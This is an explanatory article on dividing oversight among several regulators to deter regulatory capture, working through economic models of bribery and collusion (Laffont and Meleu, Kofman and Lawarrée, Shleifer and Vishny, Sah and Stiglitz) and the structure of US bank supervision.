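# Splitting oversight among several regulators to deter capture

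## What regulatory capture is and how oversight can be split

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to act for the firms it oversees and against the public purpose the law set for it. One of the older proposals for preventing it is to divide the oversight of a firm among several regulators, so that the firm must win over more than one of them. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have argued about that proposal since at least the 1970s. They have built mathematical models on both sides, run experiments, and combed the records of American banks, which often answer to more than one supervisor. (A supervisor is a regulator that examines individual firms and does not only write rules.)

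### Capture and the side deal

Suppose an inspector finds that a food factory's cold store does not stay cold and will cost $50,000 to repair. The manager mentions that the company often hires consultants with the inspector's kind of experience. The inspector then leaves the cold store out of her report, so the public sees a clean one. This is a side deal, a hidden exchange in which a regulator conceals or softens a finding in return for a benefit from the firm. The benefit can be cash, a future job or just a quieter working life.

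Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove capture, a critic must state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could refute. The critic must then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, comes closest, but even that case lacks proof that the airlines' own actions caused the shift. They concede that such a strict standard may lead them to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. Researchers can usually measure only how lenient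 a bank supervisor is, and leniency that suits the banks does not by itself meet this standard.

Capture also comes in degrees. When it is weak, regulation still does the public some good, though less than it should. When it is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency. Older theorists worried mostly about established firms that used regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement loosened to save money, as in the small example of the cold store. Firms can also capture a regulator without a side deal, by threatening political or legal retaliation, and a regulator who deals with an industry for years may come to think as the industry does. The case for dividing oversight rests mostly on side deals and is less obviously strong against the other routes, since two regulators can absorb the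 same outlook as easily as one.

### Why the firm has something to offer

A firm and its regulator can make a side deal only if there is extra profit to share, and that profit comes from what the firm knows and the government does not. Suppose a town pays a private company to supply water. The company's cost is either $8 or $10 a unit, and only the company knows which. The town needs water in either case, so it must be willing to pay $10 a unit. A company whose cost is $8 can then claim that its cost is $10 and keep an extra $2 on every unit. If the town orders 100 units at that price, the company gains $200 by lying.

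Economists call that $200 an information rent, which is the extra profit a firm keeps because the government does not know its true costs or conduct. In Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* (2000), which uses this same set-up, the rent equals the gap between the two costs multiplied by the quantity the government would buy from a high-cost firm. The government can shrink the rent by ordering less from any firm that claims high costs, but if the claim is true, the town goes short of water needlessly.

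The other remedy is to hire a regulator to find out the firm's cost. In Laffont's model, the regulator sometimes obtains proof that the cost is low and sometimes learns nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it. When she has proof, she can give it to the government, which eliminates the firm's rent, or hide it in exchange for a bribe of up to $200 from the firm. The factory inspector faces the same choice, except that the firm's gain from a bribe is the repair bill it avoids.

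### Four ways to divide oversight

A government can give each regulator a separate task. *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) reported that British water companies had separate regulators for prices, quality and the environment. Under this arrangement, a company that wins over the price regulator gains no influence over the quality regulator.

A government can also have two regulators watch the same conduct. In the United States, both the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the laws against monopolies and cartels. Congress created the FTC in 1914, when the department already had much the same job. The public justification was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont doubt this explanation, since a specialised bureau inside the department could have taken on the extra work. They lean toward the view that Congress,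 after some contested court rulings, wanted a second enforcer to limit the discretion of the first.

Rotation puts only one regulator in charge at a time. For example, a city might send a different health inspector to a restaurant each year. This year's inspector can still accept a free dinner and ignore signs of mice, but next year's inspector will check the same kitchen, so the first inspector can conceal the problem for a year at most. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn the kitchen again.

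The remaining arrangement lets the firm choose its regulator. When motorists can take their cars to any licensed garage for the annual safety test, they soon hear which garage fails the fewest cars, and strict garages lose trade. Firms with a choice of regulator can behave in the same way. Regulator shopping, also called forum shopping, is a firm's choice of the regulator it expects to be most lenient. Regulatory arbitrage is the broader practice of moving an activity, or changing its legal form, to come under lighter rules or supervision. Carpenter and Moss count it as corrosive when banks choose their markets or legal form to get the least rigorous regulator. Adding regulators under this arrangement can therefore still leave each firm with only one to satisfy.

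### Whose consent the firm needs

Under an all-must-approve rule, a firm needs the consent of every overseer, while under an any-may-approve rule it needs the consent of only one. Parisi, Schulz and Klick's *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition* illustrates the difference with two imaginary agencies that license barbers, the Ministry of Beards and Mustaches and the Bureau of Mustaches and Beards. A barber needs both licences under the first rule and either one under the second.

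The effect reverses when regulators decide whether to ban a product that is already legal. If both agencies must order the ban, the manufacturer can prevent it by winning over one of them, but if either can impose it alone, the manufacturer must win over both. Requiring all regulators to agree therefore makes it harder for a firm to get a permit but easier for it to avoid a ban. When judging any arrangement, it helps to count how many regulators the firm must win over to get what it wants.

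Whether a project needs approval from both regulators or only one matters even when every regulator is honest. Laffont shows this with arithmetic borrowed from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose two regulators each independently approve 10% of bad projects and reject 10% of good ones. If both must approve, 1% of bad projects and 81% of good ones get through. If one approval is enough, 19% of bad projects and 99% of good ones get through. Laffont finds that when the two error rates are equal, requiring both approvals is better whenever the expected harm from bad projects outweighs the expected benefit of good ones, as it might in public health or security.

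The one-in-a-hundred figure assumes that the two regulators err independently. Regulators that share information, methods, tools or pressures tend to fail together. If whatever fools one always fools the other, the second approval adds nothing and the figure goes back to one in ten.

Requiring every regulator's approval has another drawback. Parisi and colleagues consider self-interested regulators who don't coordinate. When an applicant needs permits from two of them, each demands as much as it can without regard to what the other loses, and they grant fewer permits than a single self-interested regulator would. When either permit is enough, the regulators undercut each other and grant more. For permits, then, the rule that makes it hardest for a bad firm to buy approval also gives officials the most power over honest firms.

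### Where the idea comes from

Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that all would be lost if the same man, or the same body, made the laws, carried them out and judged disputes. Forty years later James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in the *Federalist* papers, called him "the oracle who is always consulted and cited on this subject". Both men feared tyranny more than bribery. Madison can also be used to argue against having many small regulators. Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, cite him for the argument that central authority restrains self-interested factions.

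The political economist Susan Rose-Ackerman, in her 1978 book *Corruption*, was largely responsible for extending the argument from tyranny to bribery. Laffont credits her and the economist Roger Congleton with the argument that it may help to raise the number of people an applicant must bribe to get a permit. Her own summary, in the United Nations Development Programme's *Corruption and Good Governance* (1997), has a different emphasis. For licences and permits, she recommends letting applicants choose among officials, any of whom may approve the application. A qualified applicant then has no reason to pay a bribe that is more of a burden than applying again elsewhere. If a few officials become known as honest, qualified applicants go to them, the others collect less in bribes, and some may stop taking them.

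Rose-Ackerman's remedy is much weaker when applicants do not deserve the permit. They still pay bribes, though small ones, because they too can shop around. A few honest officials can even make things worse, because unqualified applicants then have fewer people to bribe and the remaining corrupt officials earn more. For police officers, who can impose costs on illegal businesses, she proposes overlapping patrols. A gambler will pay little to one officer if another may make the same demand tomorrow, because the first cannot guarantee protection. This proposal is closer to the idea that Laffont attributes to her, and later economists turned it into a formal argument that separating regulators deters side deals.

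Lawyers came to the subject through the design of government agencies, and their terms are more exact. Camacho and Glicksman call two agencies' authority overlapping only if both perform the same function on the same subject; otherwise it is distinct. For example, if one agency sets pollution limits and another issues the permits that apply them, their authority is distinct. Agencies with either kind of authority can be coordinated or independent. Coordinated agencies consult each other, share information or need each other's agreement, while independent ones act on their own. Most of the economic models concern separated regulators, each with its own information or task, who decide without consulting each other.

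Overlap between agencies could plausibly help prevent capture. Camacho and Glicksman cite the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell, who reasons that an interest group will generally find several agencies harder to capture than one. An agency may also hesitate to do a firm a favour if another agency with the same powers could expose it. But agencies that share a job may each leave it to the other, then blame each other when something goes wrong. Agencies that coordinate are better placed to notice each other's lapses, but rival agencies may be more willing to report them. Camacho and Glicksman say that which effect is larger depends on the function and the setting.

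### Who supervises American banks

Much of the statistical evidence comes from banks in the United States, where several of these arrangements exist side by side. A bank needs a charter, or licence, to operate, and its main supervisor depends on which charter it has. It can apply to the federal government, through the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), or to a state. State banks also have a federal supervisor. Those that have joined the Federal Reserve System are supervised by the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the rest by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at nearly all state and federal banks.

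| Type of bank | Who grants the charter | Who supervises | Who charges for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC | OCC |
| State bank, member of the Federal Reserve System | A state | State supervisor and Federal Reserve | State supervisor |
| State bank, not a member | A state | State supervisor and FDIC | State supervisor |
| Federal savings association, until 2011 | OTS | OTS | OTS |

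The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings associations, or thrifts, which specialise in home loans, until Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis.

A bank can switch between a national and a state charter if the new chartering authority approves. This is an any-may-approve rule, since the bank needs a charter from only one of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is funded mainly by fees from the banks it supervises, so it loses income when a national bank converts to a state charter. State supervisors also charge fees, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not bill state banks for routine examinations. A state bank has both a state and a federal supervisor overseeing the same conduct, and for many of these banks the two take turns leading examinations, which combines overlap with rotation.

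Bank examinations end in a CAMELS rating, named for the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each of these, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. A 1 or 2 means the bank is sound, a 3 means supervisors have concerns, and a 4 or 5 means the bank is in serious trouble. A worse rating can bring higher deposit insurance premiums, more frequent examinations and limits on expansion, so a bank could save money through a side deal with its examiners that improved its rating by even one point. Supervisors keep the ratings confidential, so researchers need an agency's permission to study them.

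## Models in which a second regulator makes capture harder

The main formal argument for separating regulators comes from Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). They assume that regulators will take a bribe whenever it pays better than honesty, and show that the public can gain if the government divides regulatory tasks and sources of information among several regulators. Each regulator then has less freedom to make side deals, and the government can keep all of them honest for less money.

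Laffont and Martimort prove their result only for bribe demands that a firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. A regulator who sees only part of a firm's affairs cannot tell exactly what her silence is worth to it. If it is worth $100 to some firms and $40 to others, every firm will pay $40, but some will refuse to pay $100. For demands that every firm accepts, the result still holds when the order of events or the firm's objectives change.

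Laffont later worked out a simpler version with the economist Mathieu Meleu. It first appeared as an appendix to Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* and then as *Separation of Powers and Development* (Laffont and Meleu, 2001).

### The price of one honest regulator

The town again buys water from a company whose cost is either $8 or $10 a unit, but it would now order only 50 units from a company that claims the higher cost. The information rent, R, is then $100. The probability that the cost is low, ν, is assumed to be 0.5.

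The town can look for the truth in two places, the company's books and its plant. Either search may turn up proof that the cost is $8, or it may turn up nothing. When the cost really is $8, there are four possible outcomes:

- both searches find proof, with probability p11
- only the search of the books finds proof, with probability p12
- only the search of the plant finds proof, with probability p21
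- neither search finds proof, with probability p22

If each search succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the other, these probabilities are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16.

Suppose one regulator carries out both searches. She finds proof 84% of the time when the cost is low. If she reports it, the company loses its $100, so it would pay her up to $100 to keep quiet. A bribe usually loses some of its value because the company has to disguise it as a consulting fee or a future job. Laffont and Meleu write k for the share of a bribe's value that reaches the regulator. If k is 1, she receives the full value, and if k is 0, the company has no way to reward her. With k at 0.8, a $100 bribe is worth $80 to her.

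The town can make its scheme collusion-proof, which means paying regulators enough for honest reports that no side deal is worth making. Here it must promise her $80 whenever she delivers proof. It pays only when the cost is low and she finds proof of it, so the expected reward is

ν × k × (p11 + p12 + p21) × R = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.84 × $100 = $33.60.

The company also keeps its $100 whenever the cost is low and she finds nothing, which costs the town another $8 on average. The total of $41.60 is still less than the $50 the town would pay in rent on average with no regulator.

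### Two regulators who decide separately

Now suppose the town hires an accountant to read the books and an engineer to inspect the plant. Together they can find exactly what the single regulator could, so any saving comes from the separation alone. There would be no saving if both were incorruptible.

Suppose the accountant has found proof and is thinking of hiding it, but does not know what the engineer has found. If he also has proof and reports it, the company loses its rent and has no reason to pay her. Her silence is therefore worth something only if he found nothing, and the chance of that when she has proof is 0.24/0.60, or 40%. Hiding the proof is worth an average of $32 (40% of $80), so the town can keep her honest by making an honest report worth the same average amount.

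One way to do this is to pay her $80 if she alone delivers proof and nothing if the engineer delivers it too. The town makes the engineer the same promise. The expected bill for both is

ν × k × (p12 + p21) × R = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.48 × $100 = $19.20.

| Who finds proof | Probability when the cost is low | Reward to a single regulator | Total reward to two separated regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches | 0.36 | $80 | $0 |
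| Only the search of the books | 0.24 | $80 | $80 |
| Only the search of the plant | 0.24 | $80 | $80 |
| Neither search | 0.16 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected reward, given a 50% chance that the cost is low | | $33.60 | $19.20 |

The town saves $14.40, which is ν × k × p11 × R. The p11 term drops out of what the town pays because, when both regulators have proof, an honest report by either one destroys the other's deal, and each regulator ignores the other's loss when reporting. A single regulator with both pieces of proof would destroy her own deal by reporting, so the town would have to compensate her.

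In this model, a second regulator reduces what the town must pay for honesty, but the town still has to pay something. If it hired the accountant and the engineer but offered neither a reward, the accountant would get nothing for reporting the proof and have a 40% chance of getting $80 for hiding it, so she would hide it.

### What the saving is worth

Laffont and Meleu treat a reward as money that moves from taxpayers to a regulator, whose welfare also counts, so society loses only what it costs to raise the tax. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage elsewhere in the economy, the $14.40 saving in rewards is worth $4.32 to society.

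The second regulator's time, by contrast, is a real cost, and each dollar of it costs society $1.30. On these figures, separation is worthwhile only if employing two regulators costs no more than about $3.30 extra. If the regulators' own gains are given no weight, that limit rises to $14.40. Either way, separation makes most sense when the firm's rent is large compared with a regulator's salary.

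These calculations hold the town's order at 50 units under every arrangement, but the town would change its order, since buying less from a company that claims high costs reduces the rent. With the same 30-cent tax cost, a unit that costs $10 to produce costs society $13. With incorruptible regulators, the town should stop buying when the next unit is worth $13.10. With one corruptible regulator it should stop at $13.50, and with two separated ones at $13.33. Separation therefore lets the town buy more water. It also leaves a low-cost company with a larger rent when neither regulator finds proof, so only the regulators lose from separation.

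Laffont and Meleu consider a country where some voters share in the company's profits and others do not. A majority with no stake in the company cares more about cutting its rent, so it chooses separated regulators more often than a majority of shareholders would.

### Regulators who find the same evidence

If the books and the plant tend to reveal the same thing at the same time, the accountant and the engineer are correlated overseers. They are likely to fail together, but also to succeed together, which makes their silence less valuable. In the table, the chance that at least one of them finds proof is always 84%, and only the chance that both find it varies.

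| Chance that both find proof | Chance that only one does | Expected reward, single regulator | Expected reward, two separated regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.48 | $33.60 | $19.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | $33.60 | $9.60 |
| 0.84 | 0 | $33.60 | $0 |

When the two regulators' evidence is perfectly correlated, the accountant never has proof that the engineer lacks, so the company gains nothing by buying only her silence. The town promises $80 to anyone who reports alone but never has to pay it. Laffont and Meleu conclude that in this case separation does as well as having incorruptible regulators.

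This does not conflict with the earlier arithmetic of errors, in which perfect correlation made a second approval worthless, because the table holds the overall chance of finding proof at 84%. If instead each search succeeds only 60% of the time and the two are perfectly correlated, the chance that anyone finds proof falls from 84% to 60%. The company then keeps an average of $20 in rent instead of $8, while expected rewards fall from $19.20 to nothing. The total cost to the town falls from $27.20 to $20, so correlation helps here.

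When bribes are harder to pass, with k at 0.3, the expected rewards to two independent regulators are only $7.20, for a total of $15.20, and perfect correlation raises the total to $20. The two effects cancel when k is 0.5. Under Laffont and Meleu's formula, then, it is better for regulators to look at the same evidence where bribery is easy and at different evidence where it is hard.

### Why the regulators must not coordinate

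The whole saving depends on each regulator having to decide whether to collude before knowing what the other has observed, an assumption Laffont and Meleu state in a footnote. Otherwise the two regulators could coordinate what they ask of the company.

Suppose the accountant and the engineer have both found proof and can talk. Together they can sell their silence for $100, which is worth $80 to them, or $40 each. To prevent this, the town must pay each of them $40 when both report, and $80 to anyone who reports alone. Its expected bill goes back to the $33.60 it would pay with one regulator, plus an extra salary.

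A second regulator is less of a safeguard if the two can act together on what they know. They could coordinate over lunch, or the company could carry messages between them. Knowing each other's findings does no harm by itself. If the accountant learned that the engineer had proof and expected him to report it, her silence would still be worth nothing to the company.

Separating the regulators saves the most when their findings are perfectly correlated, but this is also when coordination between them does the most damage. If they coordinate in that case, the town's expected bill rises from zero to $33.60. They also need very little communication to do so, because each already knows what the other has found.

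Laffont calls this the major weakness of the arguments for separation, and says it is naive to assume, as is usual, that the parties will not collude. His partial defence is that people who keep secrets from each other bargain badly, so a government that controls who sees which information can make it harder for the regulators to strike a deal. He admits that the possibility of collusion still weakens the case. He also warns against letting regulators supervise each other, because they can then trade favours easily.

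A poor country may have weak auditing, which makes bribes easy to pass, and an inefficient tax system, which makes rewards expensive. Both make separating regulators more valuable. But Laffont and Meleu also expect regulators in such a country to be more likely to collude with each other, and the country can less easily afford a second salary. They do not find that the advantages of separation generally outweigh the disadvantages, or the reverse.

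A regulator who specialises may also become easier to bribe, because she keeps dealing with the same few people. In the town's case this would not cancel the saving. Even if specialising raised k from 0.8 to 1 for both regulators, the expected rewards would be $24, still below $33.60. A lower starting k could rise by a larger percentage, and separation would stop saving money once specialising had raised k by 75%.

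### When both regulators expect silence

Two regulators can also both become corrupt without ever speaking to each other. In the argument above, the accountant is honest because she expects the engineer to be honest. If she expects him to take a bribe, her own silence is worth more. He may reason the same way about her, and both could then stay silent.

Whether this can happen depends on how the town pays its rewards. If it paid each regulator $53.33 when both delivered proof, and nothing to a regulator who reported alone, its expected bill would still be $19.20. An accountant who thought the engineer would be honest would still have just enough reason to report. But if she thought he would stay silent, she would take the bribe, because reporting would earn her nothing.

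Paying $80 for a lone report and nothing for a joint one costs the town the same and removes the problem. If the accountant expects the engineer to stay silent, she can collect $80 by reporting. A bribe of the company's whole rent would be worth only $80 to her, and the company may have to split that rent between the two regulators. Neither regulator therefore has a reason to stay silent. Adding a few cents to the $80 would make reporting the better choice even against a bribe of the whole rent.

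Two schemes with the same budget can give quite different results, depending on what they reward. A government that wants its regulators to check each other should reward the one who reports when the other does not, because rewarding them for agreeing gives each a reason to go along with a cover-up.

### A second auditor

In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), the economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée apply the same idea to company auditors and add punishment. They study how an owner can prevent a manager from bribing an auditor when no incorruptible auditor is available. If a second auditor checks the first, someone must then audit the second, and so on without end. Kofman and Lawarrée avoid this by having the two auditors check each other.

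Suppose the manager has $100 of hidden profit to protect. With a single auditor, the owner would have to match the manager's best offer of $100 and would save nothing. With two auditors, who both learn the truth and hold proof of it, the manager has to bribe both and can offer each at most $50. The owner makes a rule for the case where their reports differ. The auditor who told the truth gets $60, and the one who lied suffers a penalty worth $60 to him. If the reports agree, the owner pays no reward and imposes no penalty. Each auditor then faces these payoffs:

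| | The other auditor tells the truth | The other auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the truth | $0 | $60 |
| He lies | $50 − $60 = −$10 | $50 |

Both auditors tell the truth because it pays better in both columns, although each would have made $50 if both had lied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The owner never pays the reward or imposes the penalty, so the only extra cost is the second auditor's wage.

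The rule fails in the same circumstances as the town's scheme. Kofman and Lawarrée note that the auditors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same pair meet repeatedly. A large organization can avoid both problems by drawing its auditors from a large pool, but an industry with two permanent regulators cannot, because they will deal with each other for decades.

Paying two auditors for every job is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the owner can send the second one only some of the time and make up for it with a heavier penalty. If each auditor expects the other to be honest, a large enough penalty deters him, however rarely a second audit happens.

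But the auditors may also expect each other to take bribes, and then even a severe penalty has no effect, because nobody exposes anybody. Suppose the owner sends a second auditor half the time when the first reports no hidden profit, and pays $90 to an auditor who exposes a colleague. Neither auditor knows whether he is first or second. If he expects his colleague to be corrupt, he has a one-in-three chance of being second and able to collect the $90, so he will want a bribe of at least $30. The manager can afford to pay each of them up to about $67, so he can still bribe them both.

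Telling the auditors their positions every time does not prevent bribery. An auditor who knows he is second also knows his colleague has lied, so he asks the manager for at least $90. An auditor who knows he is first will accept almost nothing, because he expects the manager to buy off the second. The manager pays a little more than $90 in all and keeps the rest of the $100.

The owner can prevent collusion by telling the second auditor only some of the time that he is second, without letting the manager know when. An informed second auditor wants $90, but the manager won't offer that much because he doesn't know whether the auditor has been informed. The first auditor then runs a real risk of being exposed. If the owner informs half of the second auditors, the scheme prevents collusion as long as the penalty is worth more than $210. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest it for the Internal Revenue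 Service, the American tax authority, which could not show tax returns to outside auditors and so had to check its staff internally.

Kofman and Lawarrée's earlier paper, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), gives the owner a choice of internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external ones, who are expensive but incorruptible. They also find that a heavier punishment for the manager can backfire, because a manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe, and the owner must then pay more to prevent it.

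### Inspection before an accident and investigation after it

In the models so far, two people work on the same firm at about the same time. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) separate the tasks in time. They study whether the official who inspects a dangerous firm before anything has gone wrong should also be the one who investigates if there is an accident.

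Suppose a chemical plant receives $200 a year if it has no accident. The $200 could be a bonus or the value of a good record, such as easier permits and loyal customers. A plant that skimps on safety avoids an accident half the time, so it still gets $100 on average. If an inspector reports the skimping, the plant loses the $200 even if no accident occurs. The plant would therefore pay her up to $100 to stay silent.

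If the inspector also investigates accidents, the plant can promise her $100 in every case. If someone else investigates, he may discover both the poor safety and the bribe, and the inspector then loses whatever the plant paid her. If he finds the truth in 40% of accidents, he would discover a bribe in 20% of cases, because a careless plant has an accident half the time. The plant can usefully pay her only in the other 80%, so it would have to pay $125 in those cases to spend the same $100 on average.

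Larger bribes are harder to hide, so they lose a larger share of their value. Suppose a bribe of $100 is worth $80 to the inspector, while a bribe of $125 is worth only $93.75. She gets the larger bribe 80% of the time, so it is worth $75 to her on average. The government can then keep her honest with a reward of $75 instead of $80. If every bribe lost a fifth of its value, the $125 bribe would be worth $100 to her, or $80 on average, and separating the two jobs would save nothing.

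Hiriart and colleagues' model works differently from Laffont and Meleu's, in which the accountant and the engineer hold different pieces of evidence and neither knows what the other has. In Hiriart and colleagues' model, the inspector and the investigator both try to find out whether the plant was careful, and capture is harder because the investigator can discover a bribe the plant has already paid.

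The investigator is valuable here only because inspectors can be corrupt. If they were all honest, he would have no use, since a plant that has had an accident has already lost its $200 and has nothing left for the government to take. (This assumes that the government cannot collect damages from the plant.) When bribery is possible, investigations are worth paying for because they make the inspector harder to bribe, so inspections and investigations can support each other.

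In the main version of the model, the government doesn't need to reward the investigator, because the plant has no reason to bribe him. Hiriart and colleagues then let the plant bribe him to keep the first bribe secret. The government must now reward him too, so separation is no longer always better. Suppose a careful plant has an accident 10% of the time and a careless one 50%. Under their approximation for small bribes, separation is better only if inspections would catch a careless plant more than one time in six. Below that rate, the government spends more on rewarding the investigator than it saves on the inspector.

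Hiriart and colleagues give two real examples. For many years Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed the airlines, ran airports and air traffic control, and also investigated crashes. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The United States Department of Energy, by contrast, had separate offices for developing safety policy at its nuclear sites and for conducting safety oversight, and it merged their enforcement work into a single office. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that the merger was wise. The examples show that governments face this choice, but they don't test the model, because nobody measured capture before and after either change.

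### What the models take for granted

A side deal is an illegal contract, so if an inspector files a clean report and the company then refuses to pay her, she cannot sue. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, point out that most research nevertheless treats side deals as enforceable and simply assumes how much value a bribe loses on the way. They keep the assumption that side deals are enforceable, which gives the most that collusion could achieve, though real companies and regulators may achieve less.

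The models treat deals between a firm and a regulator as a serious risk but mostly rule out deals between regulators. Hiriart and colleagues justify this by arguing that deals between regulators might be too costly to arrange or too easy to detect. That may be true of two agencies with different staff in different cities, but it seems less likely for two officials who sit in the same meetings and expect to work together for years. The case for separation depends on deals between the firm and each regulator being easier to make than deals between the regulators, and none of the models can show whether they are.

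The kind of evidence regulators have also matters. In the town's case they have proof, but much supervision produces only an opinion, for example that a bank's managers are too optimistic. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues study a supervisor who cannot prove her opinion. She is useless to the government if her opinion is uninformative, but also if she knows the firm's costs exactly, because she and the firm can then agree on a perfect cover-up and share the proceeds. The government does best when she is well informed but not fully informed, so that she and the firm still have trouble agreeing on a price for the cover-up.

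Nearly all these models also end with no bribery, because the government pays regulators enough to refuse bribes. The models compare how much this costs under different arrangements, so a researcher can't test them simply by counting bribes. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) relaxes this by assuming that some auditors would refuse bribes without extra pay and that the owner can't tell which ones. Preventing bribery then becomes more expensive because he has to pay the honest auditors too, and he has to weigh that expense against the harm corrupt auditors would do if he didn't stop them.

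In practice, regulators are rarely paid for each honest report. Hiriart and colleagues suggest reading the rewards as promotions or a larger agency budget. This makes the models more realistic but the amounts harder to control. A government can promise $80 for a lone report quite precisely, but it is much harder to promise career benefits worth $80 to an examiner who embarrasses a colleague.

Laffont insists that the government's response is essential to the argument. Some economists worry that several officials who each demand a bribe will take too much in total, but he replies that this leaves out the government's ability to change what it pays them. His reply holds only if the government is willing to make that change. If a legislature creates a second regulator but leaves pay and promotion as they were, the models give little reason to expect less capture.

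Hiriart and colleagues make some testable predictions. Separating inspectors from investigators should lead to more investigations, and probably to larger budgets. Governments should also be more willing to separate the two in established industries such as transport, where routine has made monitoring cheap. A rise in investigations after a reform would fit their model, but it could also be explained more simply by the new agency having more staff.

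## Models in which extra regulators do not help

Laffont and Martimort's argument for separating regulators assumes that the government adjusts their pay and that they do not coordinate. Other models drop one of these assumptions or start from a problem other than side deals between regulators and firms. In these models, an extra regulator can be useless and sometimes leaves the public worse off.

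### Officials who each hold a needed permit

Suppose 300 importers each want a permit for a shipment, and the permit's value to them is spread evenly from nothing to $900. The permit is free by law, but the official who issues it demands a bribe. If P is the bribe as a share of $900, the share of importers willing to pay is 1 − P. The official's total income from bribes is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 1/2. He therefore charges $450, and 150 importers pay him a total of $67,500.

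Now suppose importers need two permits from two officials, who set their bribes independently. If the second official charges p2, the first earns most by charging (1 − p2)/2. The second reasons the same way, so each charges 1/3, or $300. An importer now pays $600 in total, and only 100 importers apply. Together the officials collect $60,000, less than one official collected alone. Both would earn more if each cut his bribe to $225, but each ignores the income the other loses when his own bribe drives importers away. With ten permits and ten officials, the total bribe rises to about $818 and only 27 importers are left.

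The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument in their 1993 article "Corruption", which concludes that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their agencies. In their example, officials extort bribes from importers, and nobody has captured the officials. But a government that adds regulators to prevent capture may well create the same extra bribes.

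If either official can issue the permit, the two undercut each other and the bribe falls toward zero. This clearly benefits importers who are entitled to the permit.

Extra regulators do not help when officials sell exemptions. Suppose each shipment owes $200 in customs duty, and an officer will let it through unrecorded for $150. An importer who would pay $60 to avoid the risk of being caught refuses, because $150 plus $60 is more than the duty. If a second officer competes and the bribe falls to $5, the same importer accepts. Bribes are now much smaller, but more importers evade the duty. A firm that captures a regulator to escape a safety rule is also buying an exemption, so competition between regulators can make capture cheaper.

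Laffont's reply, that a government can change what it pays its officials, works for the town that buys water because one regulator's honest report ruins the other's side deal. With permits, one official's honesty lets the other earn more from bribes. If the first official stops charging, the second can raise his bribe from $300 to $450 and collect $67,500. A government that relied on rewards alone would have to offer each official at least that much to issue permits free. The total would be at least $135,000, twice what it would have to offer if there were only one official.

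The two sides also assume different kinds of government. Laffont's government can design a reward scheme and stick to it, while Shleifer and Vishny describe governments that have lost control of their own agencies.

### Overseers who make the same mistakes

Extra regulators can also fail to help when everyone is honest. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. It compares two firms, either of which can accept a project, with two bureaus that must both accept it. The two firms accept more projects of every kind, good and bad. If nobody made mistakes, the two arrangements would give identical results.

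Suppose each of two overseers wrongly approves a bad project 20% of the time. How much the second one helps depends on how correlated their errors are, and the errors of most real pairs probably fall between independent and perfectly correlated.

| Correlation between the two overseers' errors | Both wrongly approve | At least one wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 32% |
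| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1 (always together) | 20% | 20% |

When every overseer must approve a project, even a modest correlation between overseers removes much of the protection. At a correlation of 0.25, bad projects get through twice as often as they would with independent overseers. When any one overseer can approve a project, correlation reduces bad approvals, but never below the number a single overseer would allow.

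Adding overseers does not prevent errors that they all share. Suppose 5% of bad projects come with a misleading safety study that fools every overseer. On the other bad projects, each overseer errs independently, and its overall error rate on bad projects is 20%. If every overseer must approve a project, 7.4% of bad projects get through with two overseers, 5.4% with three, and 5.0% with five. Adding more cannot lower the rate below 5%, because the misleading studies fool all of them.

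Whether to require both approvals also depends on how well the regulators judge projects. Laffont calculates how large the expected harm from bad projects must be, relative to the expected benefit of good ones, for requiring both to be better. Suppose each regulator approves 20% of bad projects and rejects 10% of good ones. Requiring both approvals is then better once the harm exceeds 56% of the benefit. If both error rates double, the threshold rises to 67%, because the number of good projects lost to a second required approval grows faster than the number of bad projects it stops.

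Where skilled staff are scarce, adding a second regulator can make each regulator's judgment worse. For example, a single agency with the country's best engineers might wrongly approve 10% of bad projects and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. Suppose the government splits it into two weaker agencies that each make both errors 30% of the time. If both must approve a project, 9% of bad projects get through, about as many as before, but only 49% of good ones do, down from 90%. This shortage of skilled staff is Laffont's main reason for advising poor countries to start with fairly centralised regulation of technical industries such as electricity and telecommunications, and to divide it later.

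In response, a government can try to make its regulators' errors more independent by giving them separate data, training and methods. That costs money, and it is in tension with the argument about side deals, in which regulators are cheapest to keep honest when they see the same evidence.

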